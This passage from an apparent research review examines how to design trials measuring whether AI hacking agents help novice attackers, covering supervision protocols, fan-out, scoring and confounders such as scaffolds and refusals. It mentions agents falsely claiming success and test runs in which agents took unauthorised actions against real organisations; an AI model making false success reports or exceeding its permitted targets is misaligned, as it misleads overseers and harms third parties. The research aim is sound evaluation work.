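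Sperisen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This goes beyond what they tested, since their challenges were vulnerable by design and no defender was watching. They acknowledge this limit and recommend that future evaluations include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also note that tests of offence alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

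### A year with one novice

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) studied only one beginner directing an agent, and she was one of the two researchers. She was a computer science undergraduate with about six years' experience of operating and engineering computer systems, but she had studied cybersecurity in only one university course and had never tried a capture-the-flag challenge. For almost a year she worked with CAI, the agent framework from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, mostly using Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. After practising on beginner challenges, she attempted five from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. The researchers compared her results with the recollections of 29 people who had tried those five before.

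| Challenge | Surveyed players who solved it | Their average time | The novice's time | Strategies tried (survey average, novice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 89% of 18 | 1.8 hours | 7 hours | 4.4, 19 |
| Cyber-Gateway | 100% of 7 | 0.8 hours | 1 hour | 1.7, 5 |
| Nokia | 100% of 10 | 2.3 hours | 1 hour | 2.7, 5 |
| KDF_Dream | 25% of 4 | 3.3 hours | Unsolved after 10 hours | 2.3, 20 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 50% of 4 | 7.7 hours | 4 hours | 5.0, 10 |

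She solved four of the five challenges, including one that the organisers rated hard, and was faster than the survey average on two. On every challenge she also tried more strategies and spent less time on each strategy. Schachner and Wachter think this suggests that agents could help learners explore strategy without getting stuck on the details of each tool. They may be right, but trying strategies quickly did not always lead to a quick solution. On CorpoFeed she spent about 22 minutes per strategy, less than half the survey average, but took nearly four times as long as the average to find the flag.

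In CorpoFeed, the framework could not use a debugger correctly, so she had to work out a value by hand. Someone without her technical experience might have stopped there. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge that her quick progress may be partly due to transferable skills, so her results are weak evidence about people with no technical training.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody knows how she would have done without the agent. The surveyed players volunteered through the competition's Discord server and reported their own times and skill, and only four gave figures for each of the two hardest challenges. Some of the surveyed players had used AI themselves. The company behind CAI gave the researchers early access and support, but no money. Schachner and Wachter sensibly ran no significance tests, because an average can't be estimated from one person.

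The study is more useful as evidence of how long learning takes. By the end, the student said she could do beginner-level tasks on her own and felt more confident about entering competitions. RAND's participants had eight hours. A trial lasting months would measure both what an agent does for a person and what that person learns along the way, and an attacker who planned to keep going would benefit from both.

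### Evidence from outside trials

Reports about real attackers are mixed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a beginner who breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work. The case shows that this can happen, but it does not show how many other beginners tried and failed.

Mint's *Study says AI has yet to transform cybercrime* covers research by the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums. The researchers found that AI coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled, and that using them well still took considerable technical knowledge. RAND tentatively suggests the opposite, that AI narrows the gap between novices and skilled people. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because RAND gave novices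 a defined target and a reason to keep trying, whereas forum users had to find their own. The posts also go back to November 2022, so many predate capable agents. They are better evidence of how criminals adopted AI in those first years than of what a novice could do with Claude Code in 2026.

No randomised trial that put people in charge of hacking agents appears to have been published by early December 2026. In a related study, Khorrami, Hillel-Tuch and colleagues (2026) examined capture-the-flag competitions at three levels of autonomy (a human in the loop, autonomous agents and a hybrid of the two) and required entrants to submit conversation logs and records of what their agents did. But competitions attract people who have already decided how they like to work. Contest data from the training platform Hack The Box has the same problem, and ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says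 Hack The Box* (2026) quotes the platform's warning that the findings don't establish that AI caused teams to do better. The randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing agent gave people an agent, but they were defenders sorting emails.

Government testing has concentrated on agents working alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes UK AISI's December test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route of attack. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, with their safeguards disabled and nobody defending the network. AISI noted that a human steering the agent might improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

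### The arm that would settle it

RAND could test its own conclusion by extending its completed trial with a group of novices who direct an agent. The researchers would recruit them by the same criteria, give them the same challenges and the same eight hours, and let them write their own prompts. Staff would help only with equipment faults and would record each time they did. If a process hung, the participant would have to notice and decide what to do.

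The group needn't be large, because the claim is that almost anyone could succeed. If 27 of 30 novices finished a chain, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 74 to 97 percent. If 15 finished, it would run from about 33 to 67 percent. Thirty people would be enough to tell a tool that works for nearly everyone from one that works for only half. A success rate of one half would still be alarming on chains that almost nobody had completed before.

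A trial should count installation as part of the result. Sperisen and colleagues' claim applies only to users who can install Claude Code, so researchers could have some participants install it themselves and give others a computer with the agent ready to use. If 80 percent manage the installation and 90 percent of those finish the chain, the overall success rate is 72 percent. Excluding the people who never got the agent running would raise the rate to 90 percent and overstate the threat from novices acting alone. The preinstalled group would show how much of the remaining difficulty lies in directing the agent.

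This group alone would be enough to show whether novices can now complete the attacks. Measuring how much of the change comes from the agent would require a second randomised group, run at the same time, that uses a chat assistant built on the same model. An arm in which the agent works alone would show whether it succeeds less often when novices direct it.

Researchers would also have to keep the software from changing during the study. The RAND trial took several months, and developers often update their products more frequently than that, so later participants could get a different agent from earlier ones. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes remedies collected from practitioners, including versioned infrastructure, which keeps a fixed and documented copy of the evaluation system.

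This design would be harder to use with more difficult targets. Help Net Security reports a median run on Zero Energy of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at $168 per run, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at $429 per run. These fees are small compared with participants' pay, but no one can watch an agent for 42 hours without a break. A trial at that scale would have to let operators leave and come back, so its results would partly reflect what happened while they were away.

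## Setting how closely the operator supervises

An operator who checks a 42-hour run twice a day and one who reads every command before the agent runs it are both "in the loop", but they would probably get different results. Reporting only that a human was in the loop therefore leaves part of a trial's treatment undefined. Researchers need to write down what operators can see, what they may do and when, and then randomly assign people to those rules.

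### Scales of automation

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. At the levels in between, the computer may suggest an action and wait for approval, or act first and report afterwards.

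*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so the model avoids implying, as a single scale does, that more automation always means less human control. For example, a hacking agent might scan a network unaided but need permission to use any weakness it finds. The paper also points out that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them, so an operator who no longer types commands has to monitor the commands the agent runs.

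Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars to hacking tools. At level 0 a person works without tools, and at level 1 the person uses ordinary tools and makes every decision. At level 2 an AI system suggests steps and the person carries them out, as with PentestGPT. Level 3 systems run whole attacks in well-defined situations but need people to handle unusual cases and check results. Level 4 systems handle a complete security assessment with minimal human help, which is the goal of his company's product, CAI. Level 5 systems need no human under any conditions, and in 2025 he thought no system had reached that level. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) uses a shorter scale of manual, assisted, augmented and autonomous.

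Such scales classify products, but the same agent can run with someone approving every step or with nobody watching, so a trial has to classify each session. Mayoral-Vilches credits levels 4 and 5 with the same four abilities (planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating), so the main difference between them is human oversight. He also argues that anyone who can veto an action is part of the system, even if they only review it later. Trials could adopt that rule and exclude from the autonomous arm any agent whose operator can veto its actions, even if the operator never does.

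### The Human Agency Scale

The Human Agency Scale, from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), has five levels that rate the person's involvement instead of the machine's ability. The researchers surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about how much they would want to collaborate with an AI system on particular tasks. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, later renamed the levels.

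| Level | Shao and colleagues' definition, in brief | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task alone | A1, full automation |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to perform best | A2, minimal human input |
| H3 | Human and agent are equal partners and outperform either alone | A3, equal partnership |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed | A4, agent-assisted |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | A5, human-driven |

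Higher levels are not better. Shao and colleagues say that different levels suit different tasks.

Researchers can't assign these levels as they stand because the definitions include results. H3, for example, requires the pair to outperform both the person and the agent working alone, which researchers can't know before the trial. The levels are also hard to judge. When Shao and colleagues asked 52 AI experts which level was feasible for each task, the experts' agreement was 0.511 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A trial needs levels defined by permissions, which researchers control.

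### HAS-Bench and its three channels

For each level, HAS-Bench (Wu et al., July 2026) specifies what the agent's instructions say, how the human may take part and who has authority over which actions. It divides human input into three channels. Clarification supplies information the agent lacks, feedback evaluates something the agent has already produced, and control determines whether an action is taken, how, or by whom.

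The same sentence can belong to different channels, so Wu and colleagues classify each event by its effect. They check for control first, then feedback, then clarification. Telling an agent which account to use is clarification, but logging in on its behalf is control because the human has taken over an action. By this rule, the operator in Tang and colleagues' contest exercised control by fetching a word list that a firewall had blocked.

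The benchmark has 397 tasks in six domains: retail, telecoms, airline bookings, coding, research and bargaining. None involves hacking. The humans were simulated, by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the main experiments. Four real people reviewed a sample of 79 scenarios for realism and quality, but nobody compared the simulated humans' behaviour with that of real ones. Wu and colleagues also tried three other models in the human role on 60 of the tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, simulated human input raised the success rate by 12 to 25 points, depending on the model in the human role. The benefit doesn't depend on one simulator, but simulated people may still differ from real operators, who get bored and misread screens.

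Moving from full automation to equal partnership raised the success rate by 8.4 points, averaged over five agent models. The largest gains were GPT-4.1's on a set of 30 research tasks. It solved 17 of the 26 tasks it had failed alone (65.4 percent), and its score, which gives partial credit, rose by 36.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the 30 tasks with or without the simulated human. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gained almost nothing in any domain, so it seems that an agent must be fairly capable to make use of help.

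A recovery rate counts the tasks an agent solves only with human input, but not the tasks it solves only without it. On the 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved five alone and three with the human. With the human, it solved two tasks it had failed alone but failed four of the five it had solved alone. Each task ran only once per setting, so luck may explain some of these changes, but researchers who report recoveries should report losses too.

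Wu and colleagues also tested a higher level of human involvement, in which the simulated human volunteered fixed information at a fixed point without waiting for the agent to ask. They used only coding and research tasks because in the other domains the human holds information that the agent needs to attempt the task. On coding, the success rate rose from 39.1 percent for the agent alone to 52.2 percent with equal partnership and 63.5 percent with volunteered information. On research, it rose from 13.3 percent alone to 66.7 percent with equal partnership, but only to 70.0 percent with volunteered information.

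The averages hide some negative returns. With volunteered information, 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership were solved, but 13 that had been solved under equal partnership failed. An AI judge attributed seven of those losses to information that came too early and six to information that was redundant or distracting. In five of six problem types, one channel alone also did better than all three together.

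Wu and colleagues also gave the simulated humans different personalities, such as a patient novice or a demanding reviewer, while keeping their permissions the same. The success rate varied across personalities by 22 points on coding and 33 on research, but the human's share of the steps barely changed. Real operators with identical permissions may differ just as widely, and counting their interventions might not explain why.

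These results come from older models, simulated people and tasks unlike hacking, so they are weak evidence of how much operators would add to a hacking agent. The method is more useful because it shows that researchers can define a level of human involvement as a set of permissions that software enforces.

### Four protocols for a trial

The following protocols apply the same idea to hacking.

| Protocol | What the operator sees | What the operator may do | When |
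|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The agent's next command and its output | Run the command and return the output unchanged | At every step |
| Gated | The proposed action and the evidence for it | Approve or reject | Only at gates fixed before the trial |
| Steering | A live log of plans, commands and output | Send messages, pause the agent, correct it or take over | At any time |
| Goal and result | The agent's final report | Write the goal, then accept or reject the claimed result | Before the run starts and after it ends |

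In the relay protocol, the agent plans everything but can't reach the target, so a person carries out its instructions. PentestGPT's users did similar work, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that these users also checked the output and corrected the strategy, which a relay operator is not allowed to do. The protocol measures how much of the agent's ability remains despite the operator's typing errors and delays. In chat assistance, by contrast, participants can ask their own questions and ignore the answers.

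For the gated protocol, researchers should define gates by events that software can detect. An agent might have to stop before it contacts a new machine, exploits a weakness, uses a stolen password or submits a flag. These resemble the decisions that people reportedly kept for themselves in the 2025 espionage campaign. Operators should answer from a fixed menu, because an operator who can explain a rejection in free text is steering the agent. The clock should keep running while the agent waits, since a real attacker would lose that time too. Too many gates could lead operators to approve requests without thinking. HAS-Bench gives its lowest score to requests to approve trivial actions because they create friction without protecting anything.

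Steering is probably closest to how people use coding agents, and it leaves the most to the operator's judgment. Researchers need a rule for takeovers. If an operator takes control and finds the flag by hand, the success should count toward the steering group's results, but researchers should record who found it.

The goal-and-result protocol differs from the autonomous arm only in that a participant writes the prompt and decides whether to believe the result. Comparing the two would show whether novices can prompt an agent as well as researchers can.

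A relay operator works constantly but decides nothing, while a goal-and-result operator does little work but chooses the instructions. The protocols therefore can't be ranked from one to four and analyzed for a trend, and each needs its own group. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a 20-point gap takes about 97 people per group, so testing all four protocols would take about 388 operators. A smaller trial could compare only the steering and goal-and-result protocols, which would isolate the value of supervising an agent while it works.

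Researchers should keep the agent's instructions the same across protocols wherever possible. When Wu and colleagues raised the level of human involvement, they also told the agent to give high priority to unsolicited human input, so their comparison changed the agent's instructions as well as the human's involvement. If a protocol requires different instructions, as the relay does, researchers should publish them as part of the condition.

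### When operators drift

Software can stop participants from doing what their protocol forbids, for example by locking the goal-and-result group's message box until the agent stops, but it can't make them use the permissions they have. Someone who may steer but never looks at the log is in effect working under goal and result, and someone who approves every request within two seconds isn't checking anything. Participants are likely to drift toward less supervision in these ways, since many players in Tang and colleagues' contest ended up delegating whole challenges.

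Researchers should decide before the trial what counts as following each protocol. Operators assigned to steer might have to intervene at least once after the run starts, and those assigned to approval gates might have to open the evidence before answering most requests. Researchers could also plant a request to act on a machine outside the exercise to test whether operators read what they approve.

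Another check is to give session logs to readers who don't know the assignments and ask which protocol each operator followed. If they can't tell steering sessions from goal-and-result sessions, the trial did not really compare two conditions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) labels logged conversations in a similar way, using the five levels of the Human Agency Scale and a "not applicable" option. Readers in a trial would need plainer categories, because nobody can tell from one conversation whether a human and an agent outperformed either alone.

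Researchers should keep participants who drift in their assigned groups. Suppose that 100 people may steer and another 100 work under goal and result, and that 52 percent of the first group succeed, against 40 percent of the second. Only 60 of the people who may steer ever do so, and 45 percent of them succeed, compared with 62.5 percent of the 40 who never intervene.

Operators tend to step in when a run is going badly, so the runs they leave alone were more likely to succeed anyway. This can make intervening look harmful within the steering group. Comparing everyone in the two groups avoids this error and shows a gap of 12 points in favour of being allowed to steer, which is called an intention-to-treat estimate. Dropping the 40 operators who never intervened would shrink the gap to 5 points, because it would compare the steering group's hardest runs with all the runs in the other group.

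Researchers can also estimate the effect of steering on those who used it. If permission to steer made no difference to the 40 percent who never steered, the whole 12-point gap came from the other 60 percent, and the effect among them was 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 points. This assumption could fail if people who expect to correct the agent later write a careless first prompt, which would affect even those who never intervene. The 20-point estimate is also less precise. With 100 people per group, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43 points, compared with about −2 to 26 points for the 12-point gap.

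If a trial is meant to measure what happens when attackers get a tool that allows steering, it should report the 12 points first, because some of those attackers won't steer either.

### Fan-out

An operator who doesn't need to watch an agent constantly can run several at once. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. The formula is

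fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose that an agent works for 90 minutes between requests and each request takes the operator 10 minutes. The fan-out is 90 ÷ 10 + 1 = 10. By the time the operator has spent 10 minutes on each of ten agents, the first has worked for 90 minutes and needs attention again. Attention demand, the share of the operator's time that one agent takes up, gives the same figure. Each agent needs 10 minutes out of every 100, so ten agents take all of the operator's time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, get the same answer from 100 ÷ 10 by using the robot's total activity time, which includes the interaction.

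Ten is an upper limit because it assumes that agents ask for help at evenly spaced times and that operators switch between them instantly. If operators need five minutes to remember what an agent was doing, interaction time rises to 15 minutes and fan-out falls to 7. If two agents need help at once, one has to wait.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability limits how many robots one person can manage, but the operator's estimate affects how many they actually manage. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. A nervous operator who checks every 40 minutes on an agent that can work alone for 90 minutes has a fan-out of 5. An operator who leaves agents alone for too long can run more of them, but some will sit idle or go wrong unnoticed.

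A particular danger with hacking agents is that they can go wrong unnoticed, because an agent may not recognise that it needs help. One agent in Tang and colleagues' contest spent its budget on a display problem and might never have asked for help. Researchers should therefore measure neglect time in pilot runs as the time until useful progress stops, since the time until the agent next asks for help could be much longer.

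Robot studies also tend to assume that the robots work independently. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, assume identical robots that perform separate tasks. That assumption fits ten agents attacking ten separate practice machines, but agents inside one company network can affect each other. One might trigger an alarm that gets the others shut out, or find a password that helps them all. A trial that measures fan-out on separate challenges may therefore give a poor estimate of how many agents an operator could run against a single target.

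The protocol limits how many agents one operator can run at once (fan-out). A relay operator can run little more than one, because every command needs a person. Under the gated protocol, fan-out depends largely on the number and spacing of gates. The goal and result protocol allows the most agents, since the operator only writes prompts and reads reports. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) likewise treats interface design and the robot's autonomy as determining how much free time an operator has for other robots.

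### Successes per operator-hour

Success per attempt doesn't reflect fan-out, so a trial should also report successes per hour of operator time. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and m is the number of operator minutes that each attempt takes, then

successes per operator-hour = 60 × p ÷ m.

Suppose each attempt takes 100 minutes. An operator who watches one agent throughout succeeds 60 percent of the time. An operator who runs ten agents at once can give each one 10 minutes of attention, and each agent succeeds 50 percent of the time.

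| Way of working | Success per attempt | Operator minutes per attempt | Successes per operator-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, watched throughout | 60% | 100 | 0.36 |
| Ten agents | 50% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Several agents, with false claims to check | 50% | 20 | 1.5 |
| Several agents on harder targets, with false claims to check | 10% | 28 | 0.21 |

Running ten agents lowers success per attempt by 10 percentage points but raises successes per operator-hour about eightfold. Reporting only the first figure would make dividing an operator's attention look counterproductive. The second figure is more alarming for defenders because it determines how many successful attacks a small group can carry out in a week.

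The last two rows assume that every failed run ends with the agent claiming success, and that the operator needs 20 minutes to disprove each false claim. When half of the attempts fail, checking adds 10 minutes per attempt on average and halves the number of successes per hour. It also lowers fan-out to 90 ÷ 20 + 1 = 5.5 agents, because checking counts as interaction time. On harder targets where only 10 percent of attempts succeed, the operator disproves nine false claims for every real success. Watching a single agent would then be better if it raised the success rate above about 36 percent.

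Capture-the-flag challenges hide most of the work of checking agents' findings because the scoring system rejects a wrong flag immediately. Outside these challenges, someone has to check the findings. Mayoral-Vilches cites XBOW, a company whose AI system topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws. XBOW described the system as needing no human input, but the company's security team reviewed its 1,060 findings before submitting them. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 177 hours. A trial built on flags will therefore overstate what an operator with many agents could achieve against real systems. Researchers could reduce the problem by making participants submit written claims and adding a time penalty for each wrong one.

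Operator time also needs a definition, because an operator waiting for an agent may be resting, reading the log or thinking about the next prompt. A simpler approach is to give every participant the same eight-hour shift, with enough fresh targets that the fastest operators don't run out, and count the successes.

Researchers should also assign the number of agents each operator runs, because the most skilled operators would probably choose to run the most agents. Randomly capping operators at one, five or ten agents would show where extra agents stop adding successes. That could be well below the ten that the formula predicts.

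## Separating the effect of the agent from its model, tools and permissions

Even when a trial controls exactly how operators supervise an agent, researchers can credit the agent with gains that have other causes. People in a chat arm usually open a chat product in a browser, while people in a directed arm use a computer with an agent already installed. The trial should measure the effect of who runs the commands, but the groups often also differ in their models, software and spending limits. Statisticians call these extra differences confounders because their effects mix with the one under study.

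### What else differs between the arms

Here, the agent's gain is the directed arm's success rate minus the chat arm's. Eight confounders can distort it, including the token budget, which limits how much a model can read and write. Tokens are the short pieces of text that developers use to measure usage.

| Difference | Effect on the agent's measured gain | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
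| Model version | Too high if the agent runs a newer model | The directed arm also does better on questions that need no commands, such as explaining a flaw |
| Scaffold | Too high or too low, depending on how well the scaffold suits the model | The agent's success rate changes when the same model runs in another scaffold |
| Tools | Too high if only the agent's machine comes with hacking software | Chat participants lose time finding tools, or stop at steps that need one |
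| Internet access | Too low if only the chat arm can search, too high if only the agent can | Successes follow visits to pages about the same target |
| Permission to install software | Too high if only the agent has it | Permission errors and abandoned approaches cluster in the chat arm |
| Token budget | Too high if the chat product cuts people off sooner | Chat sessions end at the cap while still making progress |
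| Time limit | Too high if agents may run on after the chat session ends | The agent's extra successes come after the chat arm's deadline |
| Refusals | Too low if the agent meets more of them, too high if chat participants do | Attempts in one arm end or change direction just after a refusal |

Giving all participants the same time limit does not confound the comparison, because part of an agent's benefit is that it runs commands faster than people can type them. The length of the limit still affects the result, since chat participants who fall far behind in an hour may catch up in a week.

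The scaffold can change the result a great deal even when the model stays the same. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran GPT-5 in three general-purpose coding agents on the XBOW benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. On the first pass, OpenAI's Codex solved 70, Pi solved 58 and OpenCode solved 57. A trial that used Pi instead of Codex would therefore measure a success rate about 12 percentage points lower. Pi and OpenCode cost less than half as much to run, partly because they gave up earlier on many failed attempts. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that Codex may suit OpenAI's models better.

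Differences in effort don't explain every gap between scaffolds. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, Kimi-K2.6 passed 3.7 percent of tests in a neutral scaffold and 16.7 percent in its maker's scaffold, although it made more tool calls in the neutral one. Qwen3.7-Max passed none in the neutral scaffold and 13.3 percent in its maker's. These are results for only two models.

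Scaffolds can also reach the same score by solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent in each of two scaffolds, but with different outcomes on 12 of 39 tasks. A trial with five challenges could make either scaffold look better, depending on which five the researchers picked.

How much the tools matter depends on why people or agents fail. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) tests the parts of a system called PentestGPT V2 separately, using the same model, GPT-5.2. Adding a layer of security tools raised the score on XBOW from 54 to 68. On GOAD, a practice company network, the agent took over two machines with or without the tools, because its failures there came from poor planning. Unequal tools would therefore badly distort a trial that used challenges like XBOW's, but might barely affect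 one that used a network like GOAD.

Internet access matters most when someone has published the solution. Models may also have read solutions during training, an advantage that restricting network access doesn't remove. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a comparison with live competitions in which excluding 71 cases of apparent memorisation lowered the average success rate by 29 percentage points. If researchers give every arm open internet access, agents can reach real systems. UK AISI recorded unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs with open access in July 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. It is safer to give every arm the same offline copy of manuals and reference pages and to use unpublished challenges.

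### Refusals

Refusals can shift the comparison in either direction. When a chat assistant refuses a request, as happened to half of the AI users in Aguirre and colleagues' trial, the user can rephrase the question or try another model. A refusal partway through an agent's run may end it, and a novice operator may not know how to resume it.

The refusal rate also depends on more than the model. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports refusals in some scaffolds but none in another that used the same models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a general OpenAI model that refused a task involving stealth, while a related model tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. Two arms that use a model of the same name may therefore face different safeguards, so researchers should count refusals in each arm.

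Evaluators also have to decide how to count attempts that end in a refusal. Suppose refusals end 30 of 100 agent attempts and 42 of the other 70 succeed. The success rate is 42 percent if all 100 attempts count and 60 percent if the refused ones are dropped. If 15 percent of chat participants succeed, the agent's gain is 27 percentage points with refused attempts included and 45 without them. The higher figure estimates what someone with approved access could do, provided that the refused attempts would have gone like the rest. An attacker without approval gets something closer to the lower figure, at least until they find a way around the refusals. Dropping refused attempts from only one arm gives a figure that fits neither case.

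### The University of Virginia comparison

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of Virginia, compared two systems that differed in nearly every way. The first was the older PentestGPT running on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to run on their own machines. As in the relay protocol, a person ran PentestGPT's commands and returned the full output without steering. The second was a newer, autonomous PentestGPT that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and carried out its own commands.

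The targets were three public practice machines. Metasploitable 2 has several independent weaknesses and no single intended route. Bob and Tr0ll each have a clear attack chain, which the researchers divided into 14 subtasks. They credited a subtask only if the transcript contained direct evidence of it, such as command output, and ignored the model's claims of success.

| Target | Older PentestGPT, Kimi K2.5, person executing | Autonomous PentestGPT, Claude Opus 4.8 |
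|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Solved in 5 of 5 trials | Solved in 3 of 3 trials |
| Bob | Solved in 0 of 1; 7 of 14 subtasks (50%) | Solved in 3 of 3; all 14 subtasks |
| Tr0ll | Solved in 0 of 2; 9 and 7 of 14 subtasks (64% and 50%) | Solved in 3 of 3; all 14 subtasks |

The autonomous system was also much faster. On Bob, Kimi's reasoning took 156 minutes, not counting the time the person spent running commands, while Claude took an average of 27 minutes in total.

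Lovelace and colleagues call this result descriptive rather than causal, because the model, the framework, the way commands ran, the degree of autonomy and the memory system all changed together. They ran Kimi, the open-weight model, only in the older system and Claude only in the newer, autonomous one, so it is unknown whether Kimi would have finished Bob in the newer system or whether Claude would have stalled in the older one.

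The samples are also very small. If the two systems had been equally good, there would still have been a one in four chance that the older system had the only failure in the four attempts on Bob, and a one in ten chance that it had both failures on Tr0ll. Public walkthroughs exist for all three machines, so either model may have recalled parts of a solution.

Provider refusals are another difference between the Claude and Kimi runs. Anthropic's restrictions interrupted some early runs until the researchers obtained approved access through its Cyber Verification Program. They excluded these interruptions as provider failures, which is sensible for a study of how well agents reason. But Claude's perfect record therefore applies to a user with approved access, whereas Kimi ran on university hardware with no provider to refuse requests.

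The same study made a cleaner comparison by switching a memory aid on and off within each system while keeping the model and target the same. On Tr0ll, the autonomous system averaged 6.3 planning decisions with the aid and 9.0 without it. Lovelace and colleagues did not attribute the difference to the aid, partly because they ran only three trials per condition and partly because the aid was meant to stop the system from repeating earlier exploration, which it had not done in either condition. Trials of agents could also check whether the problem an agent is meant to solve occurs without it. If agents help mainly by running commands quickly, participants in the chat arm should lose a lot of time to typing and pasting, which can be checked in their logs.

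### A two-by-two design

Researchers can separate the model from the agent by testing each model in both arrangements. That takes four randomised groups running at the same time. With invented success rates, the results might look like this:

| | Chat | Agent | Gain from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Newer model | 15% | 60% | 45 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 5 points | 40 points | |

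The agent adds 10 percentage points to the success rate with the older model and 45 with the newer one. The difference between these gains, 35 points, is called the interaction. The agent therefore has no single effect in this example, and the average gain of 27.5 points doesn't match the gain with either model. The effect also differs between models when measured as a ratio, since the agent doubles the success rate with the older model and quadruples it with the newer one.

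Now suppose a study compares only the older model in chat with the newer model in an agent, as the Virginia comparison roughly did, and finds a gap of 50 points. Changing the model first might add 5 points for the model and 45 for the agent, while adding the agent first might give 40 for the model and 10 for the agent. Both splits are consistent with the data, but a study with only those two groups couldn't calculate either.

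An interaction of this kind is plausible because an agent must complete many steps with little help. A model that makes frequent mistakes may fail partway through, however fast it works, while a more reliable one can finish. In chat, the person's typing and understanding may limit both models.

*AutoPentest* (2025) compared an agent built on GPT-4o with ChatGPT using the same model. The agent completed one more subtask on one of three machines and the same number on the other two, which resembles the small gain with the older model in the table. Dhakal and colleagues kept Codex fixed and changed the model. The average success rate rose from 67.3 percent with GPT-5 to 79.8 percent with GPT-5.2 and 92.3 percent with GPT-5.5, which resembles the table's agent column. But neither study had people in all four groups, and the two used different tasks, so their results can't be combined to estimate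 an interaction.

Tests of software have found that its components interact, though sometimes only slightly. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which used simulated customer-service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three scaffolds and by three tasks in a fourth. *CTIFoundry* (2026) used a full two-by-two design on threat-intelligence work, varying whether the agent had specialised tools and whether it had written instructions for each task. With the same model, removing the tools cut the score from 1.000 to 0.350 on one task but only from 0.631 to 0.623 on another.

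To detect the 35-point interaction in the invented example, with the usual 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each of the four groups is approximately

n = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 0.35² ≈ 40,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)². A trial with 160 people could therefore detect this very large interaction. The same 160 people would be far too few to confirm the agent's 10-point gain with the older model, which needs about 199 people in each of the two groups.

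### Remedies

Giving both arms the same model removes one confounder, but results still depend on how well the model fits its scaffold, the software around it. Developers tune models for their own tools. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5 percent better in Anthropic's own scaffold than in the benchmark's general-purpose one. *Cochise* (2026) recommends putting every model in a single neutral scaffold so that researchers can swap models from different vendors. This keeps the software constant but may handicap some models more than others. Testing a second scaffold would show how far the conclusion depends on the first.

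Custom interfaces create a related problem. If chat participants use a clumsy interface built by the researchers while the directed arm gets a polished commercial agent, the agent's gain will look too large. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that its video and voice interfaces were less refined than the public products. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, advises researchers to test custom interfaces rigorously before a study begins.

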